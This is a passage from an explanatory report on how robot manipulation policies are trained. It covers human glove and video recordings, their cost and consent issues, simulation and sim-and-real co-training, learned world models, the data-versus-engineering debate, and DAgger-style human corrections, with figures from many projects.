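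The same project also varied how many people recorded the glove demonstrations while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. Increasing the number of people from 1 to 100 raised the score from 12.7 to 40.1. People fold towels in different ways, and a policy trained on only one person's method may do badly when the towel ends up in a position that person never produced.

Human recordings are usually most useful alongside robot data. In Liber-0's tests, combining glove recordings with a quarter of the robot demonstrations gave a score of 75.6, slightly above the 72.8 from all the robot demonstrations without glove recordings. UniDex, another project in Pei's survey, had almost no success without robot data and found that two human demonstrations were about as useful as one robot demonstration.

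Adding too much human data can also lower a robot's success rate. DexWild recorded 9,290 demonstrations by people wearing gloves in 93 places. With two parts human data to one part robot data, it reached 68.5% success in unfamiliar surroundings, about four times the rate with robot data alone. A ratio of five to one did worse than two to one.

### What the recordings leave out

People who are recorded doing tasks with their own hands can feel what they touch, which teleoperators often can't. Their movements may therefore show better ways of handling cloth or tight lids, but most recordings don't include the forces their hands apply.

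The gap affects handheld grippers too. When a teleoperator presses a robot's gripper against a table, the recorded command can be a position slightly below the surface, which makes the robot push down. When a person does the same with a handheld gripper, the recording shows only that the gripper stopped at the surface. A policy trained on that recording may learn to touch the table without pressing.

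Sensors can supply some of the missing information. TouchScale collected 500 hours of data with gloves that measure pressure across the whole palm. According to Pei, an extra stage of training on this data raised the success rate from 22.5% to 57.5% on four tasks involving contact. In another project, RealDexUMI, people wore the robot hand that would later do the work. The policy succeeded in 88.75% of trials with touch sensing and 70% without it.

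But touch data doesn't transfer easily between sensors. When tested on a type of sensor absent from its training data, TouchScale's model predicted the contact area with an overlap score of 0.383, where 1 is a perfect match. Pei thinks it's safest to record with the same sensor the robot will use.

Differences between human hands and two-finger grippers also limit what a robot can use from recordings of people. If people record with a handheld gripper, they have to find a method that works with two fingers, so the robot can use more of the recording. Researchers can instead build robots that resemble people. With the same glove data, Liber-0's robot, which has a more human-like wrist and camera placement, scored 28.3 points higher than a conventional arm.

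Data from human hands can help a robot whose hands are a looser match, if training then adapts to that robot. Zheng and colleagues used a 22-joint hand in pretraining, then switched to a humanoid with a three-finger hand. When they included some data from that humanoid in an intermediate training stage, the robot put away pens and dishes better than a version that hadn't been pretrained on human data.

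Some footage is unusable, for instance when the hands leave the picture or the tracking fails. XRZero-G0, a project with over 2,000 hours of wearable recordings, found that 85% of its data was valid. Its collection process included built-in checks, and the valid share may be lower for footage from an ordinary working day. The people in Kareer and colleagues' study repeated set tasks for the camera, and the researchers acknowledge that learning from passive recordings of everyday life will require further work.

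Processing the recordings is also expensive. Zheng and colleagues used 256 of Nvidia's GB200 processors for the first stage of training. Generalist reports compressing dozens of petabytes of data, using about 10,000 processor cores and laying new internet lines to upload recordings. A university group could copy the grippers fairly cheaply, but not the rest of this operation.

### The people who make the recordings

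Pei cites industry estimates that egocentric recording in China costs 100 to 200 yuan an hour, compared with 500 to 1,000 for teleoperation. At those prices, a million hours of egocentric video would cost about $15 million to $29 million. The estimates come from secondary sources, and Pei regards them as rough.

Handheld-gripper recordings reportedly cost $0.60 to $1.20 per episode. In one large dataset, YUBI, the average episode lasted about 25 seconds. If 25-second episodes cost that much, an hour of data would cost about $85 to $170, no cheaper than the Chinese teleoperation quote. Buyers presumably get longer episodes for that price, or use the method more for its variety than for its cost.

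People who film themselves earn about $1 to $15 an hour, depending on the region. Buyers typically pay per accepted hour, so the people filming bear part of the cost of failed recordings. If a buyer pays $5 per accepted hour and rejects 30% of the footage, the person filming makes $3.50 per hour recorded, not counting time spent setting up equipment.

Recording people takes considerable work. Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week in November 2025, which would take at least 250 people working full time even if every working hour produced an hour of data. Sunday, which makes household robots, reports about ten million episodes from more than 2,000 contributors wearing gloves that cost around $200, an average of up to about 5,000 episodes per contributor.

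A head-mounted camera raises consent problems that mostly don't arise with a robot in a mock kitchen. It may record a contributor's children, letters and computer screen, or a shop's customers and other staff, and the contributor can't consent for other people. Pei recommends storing a consent record with each recording, along with a pseudonym for the person and a note of whether identifying details have been removed. China's first quality standard for this kind of dataset, which took effect on 1 November 2026, covers eight qualities, including completeness, diversity and security, but none specifically about consent or pay.

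Contributors may also be helping to automate their own jobs. Retail and consumer goods make up a fifth of the *EgoScale* video, and repair services and food account for more than a tenth each. GEN-1 did best on paid work such as packing phones and folding boxes. Contributors paid by the hour are paid once for a recording that the company can use to train many models. A worker whose employer asks for recordings may find it hard to refuse. These concerns are reasonable, even though a 99% success rate on a few tasks doesn't show that a robot can do a whole job.

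### Learning from one demonstration

In most of these projects, teaching a robot a new task meant changing the policy's parameters. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) describes a model that can sometimes attempt a task after seeing one demonstration, with no further training. The model keeps the last 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and movements in memory. An operator inserts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into that memory, and the robot tries to repeat the task from its own starting position.

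The demonstration is usually recorded with a handheld gripper or on the robot itself. Generalist also used demonstrations from a simulator, although GEN-1.5's pretraining contained no simulated data. In some cases, a person could do the task by hand in front of the robot's cameras.

Across 10 tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of trials on average. After brief training, with ten parameter updates using five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. Generalist says the skills learned from a single demonstration were more brittle than those learned through training.

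Nobody has replicated these results either, and the tasks were short. Hugging Face's T-shirt-folding demonstrations lasted about 83 seconds, too long to fit in GEN-1.5's memory. An operator could try giving the model several shorter demonstrations instead. In one test, it combined separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking out money, and generated the movements in between.

It's also unclear how new the tasks were to the model. Generalist didn't prepare its pretraining data for these tests, but it didn't exclude similar activities either, and people open jars in many homes. The ten updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which Generalist takes as a sign that the process was "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If so, one demonstration is enough only because the model has already learned from a vast number of others.

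### Whether robotics is still limited by data

The GEN-0 announcement has a section titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The claim has some basis. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would have gone from 270,000 hours to about 490,000 in the five months before GEN-1, close to the figure of over half a million that it later gave. A year at that pace would produce 52 times as many hours as π0 had. For a company with thousands of recording devices, the number of robots and teleoperators no longer limits the amount of pretraining data.

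But more data still helps, which suggests that it remains a limit. Generalist's own results improved with more pretraining, and *EgoScale* and Xiaomi's tests found no plateau as data increased. Xiaomi gained more from adding data than from using a larger model, and concluded that the volume of data was probably the main bottleneck. Half a million hours is also only 57 years of recording, while a large text corpus would take about 90,000 years to read.

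Most developers can't use Generalist's recordings. Pei cites a Chinese provincial data bureau's estimate that the country had about 500,000 hours of legally compliant data from real interactions, while companies needed tens of millions. Estimates of this need vary widely, but they suggest a shortage.

Recordings of people moving ordinary objects are now fairly cheap to collect, but recordings with accurate force and touch data remain scarce. Recordings of what happens when a particular robot makes a mistake are also scarce, because human hands don't make the same mistakes. GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of human data, but it still needed about an hour of robot data for each task and learned partly from the robot's own attempts.

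## Simulation, engineering and robots already at work

A simulated robot can drop a thousand mugs in an hour without breaking one, and software puts each mug back on the table. A physics simulator stores the position, speed and mass of every object and uses equations of motion to calculate where each one will be a fraction of a second later. It also stores every command, so simulated attempts come with complete action labels. People still have to build the scene and write a test for success, but they don't have to steer the robot through each attempt.

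### Practising in thousands of worlds

Suppose engineers want a four-legged robot to walk. They write a reward that gives points for moving forward and subtracts them for falling. A graphics processor simulates thousands of copies of the robot at once, all using the same policy. Each copy tries slightly different movements, and the policy learns from all of their rewards by reinforcement learning. If 4,000 copies run at normal speed, an hour of computing provides 4,000 hours of practice, or about five and a half months. Early in training, the simulated robot falls constantly, which would soon wreck a real one.

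A policy that has practised in only one simulated world may come to depend on details that differ in reality, such as the exact grip of the floor. Domain randomisation reduces this risk by giving each copy different physics. One robot might walk on a slippery floor with an extra kilogram on its back, while another has a good grip but a motor that responds 20 milliseconds late. Write φ for one set of physical settings, and J(π, φ) for the total reward that policy π can expect in a world with those settings. Training looks for the policy that maximises

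average of J(π, φ) over all φ in the chosen ranges.

Engineers then don't need to know the floor's exact friction, as long as the real value lies within the range. But Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* that choosing the ranges can take a lot of careful work. Ranges that are too narrow may miss the real conditions, and ranges that are too wide may produce a policy that is overcautious everywhere.

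Goldberg writes that simulated data works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. One reason is that these robots have few contacts to simulate. A drone in flight touches nothing, and a walking robot usually touches only the ground. Small errors are also easy to correct. If a foot slips a centimetre further than in simulation, the sensors detect it and the policy can adjust the next step.

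### Friction and contact

Handling objects leaves less room for error. The contacts between a gripper and an object keep changing, materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic differences in the surfaces. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Suppose a two-finger gripper lifts a 400-gram mug by squeezing its sides. If each finger presses with force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, the mug stays up only if

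2μN ≥ mg,

where mg is the mug's weight, about 3.9 newtons. When μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3.9 newtons. When μ is 0.4, it has to press with 4.9. A policy that learned to press with 4.2 newtons in a simulator with the higher friction would lift the mug every time there, then drop every real mug with the lower friction.

Randomising friction would teach the policy to squeeze harder, which is fine for a mug but might crush a paper cup. Randomisation also can't add effects that the simulator leaves out. If simulated towels never cling to themselves, varying their weight or friction won't prepare a robot for a towel that does.

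Simulation has worked for some tasks, though Goldberg calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg report in *PRIME-1* that Ambi Robotics used simulation from 2018 to train robots to grasp many kinds of items. Those robots use suction cups, which avoid some of the difficulties of fingers. Zhang and colleagues trained policies only on simulated episodes, and these policies succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the mismatch between simulation and reality as very complex, but still predicts that simulation will be a cost-effective way to develop robots.

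### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

A simulator doesn't need to be as accurate if the policy also learns from real data. Maddukuri and colleagues, including Goldberg, tested this on a Franka arm in a kitchen and a GR-1 humanoid at a table. They recorded 50 real demonstrations for each of the arm's three tasks and 20 for each of the humanoid's.

They then built simulated versions of the tasks, which they call digital cousins. These have the same robot, goal and kinds of object as the real tasks, but details such as the shape or colour of a cup may differ. People demonstrated each task in simulation, 100 times for the arm and 10 for the humanoid. Software cut these demonstrations into segments that each involved one object, moved the segments to match new object positions, and joined them into new trajectories. This produced 10,000 demonstrations for each of the arm's tasks and 1,000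 for each of the humanoid's. The researchers also used existing simulated data from other tasks and scenes.

The policy learned by behavioural cloning from both sources, minimising

α × (error on simulated data) + (1 − α) × (error on real data),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the simulated data. In practice, it was the probability that a training sample came from simulation.

| Task | Real data only | With both kinds of simulated data |
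|---|---|---|
| Moving objects to a sink | 44% | 72% |
| Moving objects to a cabinet | 38% | 72% |
| Closing a cabinet door | 10% | 100% |
| Moving a cup | 65% | 85% |
| Moving a carton of milk | 50% | 80% |
| Pouring | 65% | 90% |
| Average | 45.3% | 83.2% |

The average rose by 37.9 percentage points. Without the cabinet door, the gain would be about 27 points. Digital cousins alone raised the average to about 81%, so most of the benefit came from simulations built for the task. The paper gives an average of 76.8% for the existing simulated data alone, but its six task results average 73.5%.

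On the cup task, with 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 from its digital cousin, the policy did best when 99% of the samples came from simulation, succeeding in 95% of trials. Raising the proportion to 99.5% and 99.9% cut the success rate to as low as 60%. An even split was also worse than 99%. If all the demonstrations were equally long, an even split would use each real one 50 times as often as each simulated one, so the policy might memorise the 20 real recordings. At 99%, it would use each simulated demonstration about twice as often as each real one. The 99% figure therefore reflects the amount of simulated data, and a team with more real demonstrations might need a different mix.

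Simulated variety also helped with situations that the real demonstrations left out. It raised the humanoid's success rate at picking up unfamiliar objects from 10% to 80%, and from 43% to 100% when the researchers put the cup in the middle of the table, where no real demonstration had placed it. The simulated camera had to be roughly in the right place, though. With the default camera position, success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70%.

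The comparison doesn't hold human work constant. For the arm, people made twice as many demonstrations in simulation as on the real robot, and some of the gain might have come from that extra teaching. This matters less for the humanoid, which had only 10 extra human demonstrations per task. The tasks were mostly picking things up and putting them down. In the pouring task, the robot poured a ping-pong ball, which is much easier to simulate than water. Maddukuri and colleagues say that liquids and soft objects remain hard to simulate accurately, so their method may help less with laundry.

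It's still not fully clear why mixing simulated and real data works. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) attributes most of the effect to how the policy represents the two kinds of data. Its representations of simulated and real cups need to be similar enough that what it learns about one applies to the other. But the policy also has to tell them apart so it can act differently where simulation and reality differ.

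### Trajectories and scenes made by software

Nvidia used the same method of cutting and rejoining demonstrations on a much larger scale. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on an earlier model in the same series as GR00T N1.7, reports 780,000 simulated trajectories, which software made in 11 hours from a few dozen human demonstrations. The software replayed each new trajectory in the simulator and kept only the successful ones. The trajectories total 6,500 hours, an average of 30 seconds each. At the Chinese quote of $117 an hour, teleoperating a robot for that long would cost about $760,000.

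The trajectories are less varied than their number suggests. For pretraining, the team generated 10,000 trajectories for each of 54 pairs of containers or surfaces, such as a plate and a basket. All 540,000 show the humanoid moving an object from one place to another. The positions and objects change, but a policy can't learn to fold a towel or unscrew a lid from this data.

A second method used video generators instead of a physics simulator. The team trained them on 88 hours of teleoperation, then gave them opening frames from real recordings with new instructions. The generators produced 827 hours of video showing the robot carrying out those instructions. A language model removed clips that didn't follow the instructions, and other models estimated the missing action labels. The process used about 105,000 processor-hours, or 127 for each hour of video. At $1 per processor-hour, the video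 would cost slightly more than teleoperation in China. The generators can produce scenes that are hard to simulate, such as a cup's contents spilling into a bin, but the paper doesn't measure how much such clips help a robot.

Nvidia claims that adding synthetic data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40% over real data alone. The company doesn't say in its announcement which tasks this covers or whether the 40% means percentage points.

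Simulated data can also start from an ordinary photograph. *IGen* (Gu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turns a picture into a three-dimensional scene, uses a vision-language model to plan the task, calculates the robot's movements, and draws what a camera would see at each moment. Web photographs show far more kitchens than a teleoperation centre can build, so this could supply some of the variety that robot data lacks. Gu and colleagues report that policies trained only on such data did about as well as those trained on real data. But once the gripper closes, the software moves the object as if it were rigidly attached, so the data can't show a mug slipping or a towel bending in the robot's grip.

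### A simulator that learns from video

*DreamDojo* describes a different kind of simulator, which learns from video how the world changes instead of using equations that engineers wrote. Researchers call this a world model. If sₜ is the current image and aₜ is the robot's command, the model samples the next image from

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next image given the current image and the command. Repeating this step produces a video of what might happen if the robot carried out a series of commands. Such a model could show a towel wrinkling without anyone having written equations for cloth.

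The 44,711 hours of human video used to train DreamDojo don't include robot commands, so the researchers first trained another model to compress the difference between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers. A decoder had to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Because there were only 32, they had to describe mainly what had moved. DreamDojo then learned to predict video using these numbers in place of commands. Finally, the researchers replaced the layer that takes in the numbers with one for a particular robot's commands, and trained the model on recordings of that robot.

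The finished simulator produces about 11 frames a second and can run for more than a minute. When 12 volunteers compared clips, they preferred the physics of the larger DreamDojo model, which was pretrained on human video, over that of a model without this pretraining 73.5% of the time.

The researchers used DreamDojo to test policies for packing fruit on an AgiBot robot. They took versions of a policy from different points in its training and ran each one in 20 real scenes and in simulated copies of them. The real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.995, so DreamDojo could show which versions were better. But the simulated success rates were often too high, because DreamDojo had difficulty simulating subtle failures. It also simulated unusual movements, such as slapping, poorly.

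An error that doesn't affect a ranking can still mislead a policy that trains inside the simulator. Suppose a careful grasp of a pear succeeds 80% of the time in reality and a hasty one 40%. If the model rarely shows a pear slipping, the simulated rates might be 85% and 90%. Reinforcement learning would then teach the robot to grab hastily, and longer training would strengthen the habit. The policy would also get little practice at recovering from slips. The *DreamDojo* experiments don't test this, because no policy trained inside the model. The 0.995 correlation is limited reassurance, because the policies behind it learned from a dataset of demonstrations and couldn't exploit the simulator's mistakes.

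A safer use of the model is to help choose between actions that existing policies propose. In another fruit-packing test, five versions of a policy each proposed an action, DreamDojo predicted the outcomes, and a separate model chose the one that looked closest to completing the step. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with choosing among the proposals at random. In the group whose versions differed most, it was also 17% better than the best single version.

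### Goldberg's case for engineering first

Goldberg proposes collecting real data from robots that already do paid work. His plan starts with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses geometry and physics to calculate a robot's movements step by step. Engineers can test and repair each part separately. They combine these methods with machine learning to make a robot reliable enough for one job. Customers then pay for the robot's work while it records data, which improves the robot and helps it learn a related skill. He calls this cycle a data flywheel.

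Goldberg's examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's parcel-sorting machines. Ambi collected 22 robot-years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels, which works out to about 520 per robot-hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour. Three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%, far below the 10% of Hugging Face's best shirt-folding policy, though sorting parcels is a simpler task. Ambi has also started moving to the related skill of stacking parcels.

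The data has improved Ambi's own systems. Satish and colleagues pretrained a model called PRIME-1 on 20 million images from the machines, then trained it further for two tasks. Its errors in judging depth were 19% lower than those of Ambi's previous best model, and its errors in predicting whether a suction grasp would work were 16% lower. By January 2025, Ambi had 200,000 hours of data and had used only about a tenth of it for these tasks.

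But 22 years of handling parcels may teach a robot little about handling towels. The machines lift boxes and bags with suction cups, in similar surroundings, thousands of times a day. In pretraining, PRIME-1 learned to reconstruct one camera's view from another's, without using the robots' movements. When Satish and colleagues replaced Ambi's images with public ones from elsewhere, errors in judging depth rose by 23%. They take this as evidence that a model needs data from its own setting, although they don't say whether the two collections were the same size. If they're right, parcel data would probably be a poor substitute for data from homes.

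Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots need varied data and that most industrial robots are too repetitive to provide it. He expects robots to add one related skill at a time. Each new skill would have to be similar enough to the previous ones for robots to learn it from the old data, and valuable enough for someone to buy. Stacking parcels meets both conditions, but it's hard to see a profitable series of steps from there to folding laundry.

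Ambi's data collection doesn't seem to have sped up much either. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that the company had passed 250,000 hours and 150 million parcels. That is about 50,000 hours more than 13 months earlier, close to its previous average of 50,000 a year, although both totals are rounded. Goldberg, a co-founder of Ambi, also has a financial interest in the approach. Still, customers cover the cost of the data, which is an advantage over a teleoperation centre.

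### Will data solve robotics?

In August 2025, *Science Robotics* published Goldberg's proposal alongside Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues' *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), a debate that Goldberg had moderated at a conference in Atlanta that May. According to the blog post *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), the organisers assigned three roboticists to each side, and all six personally favoured some combination of data and models (mathematical descriptions of how bodies move and interact).

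Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued for data. Their best argument is that nobody can write down equations for everything a robot will meet. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus said physics provides clean models of controlled settings, but the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. She said such models can't capture folding laundry, for example. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began recovering from errors in ways engineers previously had to program. Garg argued that roboticists have to do a lot of empirical work before they can find simpler explanations.

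Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park argued that data isn't enough. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't", which would be unacceptable where a failure could hurt someone. Park said a robot able to handle more than 99% of situations could still cause a disaster in the rest. He also objected to the cost of collecting and training on so much data. Billard argued that a new recording matters only if it adds information, so collecting ever more data is wasteful. In the handheld-gripper experiments by Lin and colleagues, extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, which supports her argument.

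Advocates of learning from data have the better case on soft and irregular objects, because people can demonstrate a fold that nobody can describe in equations. But Tedrake's apple example doesn't resolve Kaelbling's objection, because a robot that recovers from many errors may still fail badly in a situation its training didn't cover, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't show in advance which situations those are.

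A question from the audience also showed that the two sides overlap. Simulated data comes from equations that people wrote, so a policy trained on it depends on both data and models. The 780,000 trajectories behind GR00T N1, for instance, combine a few dozen human demonstrations with extensive physics simulation.

*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, another blog post about the debate, predicts that data will eventually solve robotics, with robots improving by collecting their own data rather than relying only on human demonstrations.

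### Vedder's case for practice in simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder thinks that most of this practice will happen in simulation. He bases his argument on the history of language models. Developers first pretrained models on web text, then post-trained them on chosen examples, many written by paid workers. Since 2024, they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Vedder credits reinforcement learning with making the models much more reliable at mathematics and programming.

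He places robotics between the first two steps. He describes GPT-6 Astra as the first publicly released vision-language model pretrained on both egocentric video and teleoperation data, and reports that it can control robots in basic tasks without further training. But he expects that copying people, even on a large scale, will leave robots too unreliable. People could correct a robot's mistakes, but he thinks they can't do this for every new task.

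Vedder therefore wants to recreate real tasks in a simulator, let the pretrained policy practise there with reinforcement learning, and then return it to the real robot. He specifies a traditional simulator, not a learned one like DreamDojo. One advantage is that engineers can measure friction or mass and correct the simulator's settings, while nobody can adjust how a pear slips in a video model.

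One weakness in the comparison with language models is that a simulated towel only resembles a real one, whereas a maths problem is the same during training and afterwards, and a computer can check the answer exactly. As a result, a policy can earn full reward in simulation for a fold that fails on a real towel. Vedder's plan therefore depends on simulating contact accurately, which Goldberg lists among the field's great unsolved problems.

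Pretraining may ease that problem. A policy that has already learned from people needs simulation only to become more reliable. The co-training results also suggest that an imperfect simulator can help when real data is available. The plan should work soonest for rigid objects, such as the cabinet door the robot learned to close every time. For laundry, robots will probably need to practise on real cloth as well.

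## Human corrections, and why copying alone goes wrong

A robot learning on real cloth needs someone nearby to step in when it fails, and researchers can use these interventions as training data. Many researchers, usually citing the scarcity of demonstrations, argue that people should spend less time recording demonstrations and more time correcting robots.

### The argument from scarcity

Demonstrations are expensive to record. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy for folding a cardboard box and closing its lid. After pretraining alone, it never succeeded. The researchers recorded another 10 hours of demonstrations, with strict rules so that every operator worked similarly, but performance rose to only 24%. They expected more demonstrations to help but thought it "prohibitively expensive" to collect them for every dexterous task,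 so they recorded corrections instead, in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours.

A small set of demonstrations also leaves most situations uncovered. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) studied long household tasks in which a robot moves around a room while using both arms. They considered it impractical to demonstrate every situation the robot might encounter.

Someone watching the policy can see where it goes wrong. If a robot folds a towel well but keeps missing the second corner, the person can take over for that grasp alone. In a fresh demonstration, they would spend most of their time on steps the robot already does well. Ai, Luey and colleagues therefore argue that corrections where the policy fails can be worth more than further demonstrations of what it has mastered. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also reports that interactive teaching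 reduces the effort of collecting demonstrations, though it found few studies of dexterous tasks on real robots.

The case for human corrections is stronger than the argument from scarcity suggests, because that argument combines two different problems. Demonstrations are expensive, though cheaper recording could reduce the cost. Skilled operators also rarely make a policy's mistakes, so their demonstrations don't show how to recover from them. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1% of the DROID dataset and found that only 3.68% of the episodes included a recovery, meaning a movement back to an earlier, familiar position. Even if demonstrations were free, a million perfect folds might not show a robot what to do when its gripper closes without grasping anything.

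The robot still has to learn some of the task by copying first, which is why the box-folding team began with demonstrations.

### How small errors compound

A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photo it gets. If the gripper stops a centimetre short of the towel's corner, the next camera image shows closed fingers holding nothing. The demonstrations may contain no image like it, so the policy's next action is less reliable and may take the robot into a situation even less like the demonstrations. Researchers call this compounding error.

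Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes. In the situations that the expert encounters, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. Then

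extra cost of behavioural cloning ≤ T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the worst possible cost for 100 steps. A policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time could therefore fail completely.

An average error rate of 1% over 100 steps allows one mistake per attempt. In the worst case, the policy always makes that mistake at the first step and never recovers, so all 100 steps go wrong. Most policies would do better. If every step has the same 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the policy makes no mistakes in 37% of attempts, and on average about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong.

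The cost is much lower if the robot can recover. Ross and colleagues show that for a policy with error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself,

extra cost ≤ uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u = 1, the limit is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 for cloning.

This improvement depends on the task. If the robot misses a corner, an expert can open the gripper and try again, so u is small. But if it drops a glass, nobody can complete the task, so u may be close to T, and uTε is hardly better than T²ε. The policy also has to keep its error rate at 1% after it has gone off course, which is difficult if it has only seen flawless demonstrations.

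Ross and colleagues tested this in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated the steering, but training on more of their laps didn't improve the policy, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner's demonstrations included no jumps from that close.

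### From DAgger to human takeovers

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and behavioural cloning produces a first policy.
2. The policy runs, and software records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Researchers add these examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
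5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the gripper closes short of the towel, the expert's label might be to open it and move forward a centimetre. The next policy then learns from an example of how to recover from that mistake.

Early policies can make mistakes that later ones never would. To avoid wasting labels on those mistakes, researchers can let the expert choose some of the actions while the policy runs. In one version, the expert controls every step in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third.

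In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled examples. The kart almost never left the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies will have an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error any single policy could achieve across the situations collected in all rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof assumes that the training error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which is generally not true for neural networks. For current robots, the result explains why DAgger should help but doesn't guarantee how much.

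DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to label actions without controlling the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe. It can also make the labels worse, because the robot doesn't respond to the person's input and so seems to lag. In their human-gated version, the person takes over only when necessary, as in Hugging Face's project, and training uses the actions they took while in control. This worked better than DAgger or behavioural cloning in simulated and real driving. But the person no longer labels every situation the policy reaches, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

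Equipment can make the handover easier. Ai, Luey and colleagues used motorised leader arms that copy the robot's movements while the policy is in control, so the arms are already in the right position when a person takes over. The person takes control of the whole robot by touching a grip and returns control to the policy by letting go. The parts for the two-armed version cost about $1,257.

### Corrections compared with fresh demonstrations

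In the clearest test, from the same project, Ai, Luey and colleagues trained a policy for each of eight tasks, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 episodes with human corrections. They collected the corrections in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round. They tested each real-robot policy 25 times and each simulated policy 250 times.

| Task | Before | 100 more demonstrations | 100 corrected episodes |
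|---|---|---|---|
| Moving strawberries (simulated) | 53% | 56% | 93% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Boxing up books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Making microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turning on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| Average | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

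The groups have the same number of episodes but may differ in hours of human work. In *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026), corrected episodes took about 2 minutes each and ordinary demonstrations about 1.5. At those rates, 100 corrected episodes take as long as 133 demonstrations. The extra 33 demonstrations probably wouldn't close the 36-percentage-point gap. The operators also steered for only part of each corrected episode, and training used only those parts.

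In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene but software calculated the corrective movements, so those results don't fully reflect human corrections. Corrections had a similar advantage in the six real tasks, which averaged 63% after extra demonstrations and 95% after corrections.

Repeated retraining accounted for a smaller share of the gain. When the researchers collected all 100 corrected episodes before retraining, the simulated policies still reached 89% on the strawberries and 80% on the fridge. Over four rounds, the time operators spent steering per episode fell by an average of 72% across the eight tasks.

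Hu and colleagues also told operators to correct the robot by first steering it back to a familiar position, then completing the step that failed. If a hanger catches on a shirt collar, for example, the operator pulls the hanger out and inserts it again. The episode then ends, because later steps would start from a position the policy had reached only with help.

Learning to back out gives the robot more chances. If each attempt to insert the hanger succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back out, it succeeds within three attempts with probability

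1 − 0.4³ = 94%.

Hu and colleagues' policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data, including the initial demonstrations. They compare this with an earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, which reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations. They estimate that those demonstrations took about 89 hours, assuming one minute each. The projects used different robots and policies, so we can't attribute the whole difference to corrections.

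Hu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by recording more full demonstrations on their own robot. Their method needed at most half as much data to do equally well, but they tested this on only one real task, the shirt. Their measure of human effort left out attempts the robot completed alone, although someone had to watch those too.

Corrections can still help when demonstrations are plentiful. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, trained a robot to fold clothes. Its success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120, but was no higher with 160 (82%). In a separate experiment, three rounds of corrections raised a policy's success rate from 58% to 93%. The two experiments started from different policies, so they don't show how many hours of demonstrations would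 match an hour of corrections. But they support the view that additional demonstrations eventually stop covering the robot's remaining failures.

Xu and colleagues also directed more of the corrections to the steps that failed most. If a task has N steps and the policy succeeds at step i with probability sᵢ, that step's share of the corrections is

wᵢ = 0.05 + (1 − 0.05N) × dᵢ / (d₁ + … + d_N), where dᵢ = 1.05 − sᵢ.

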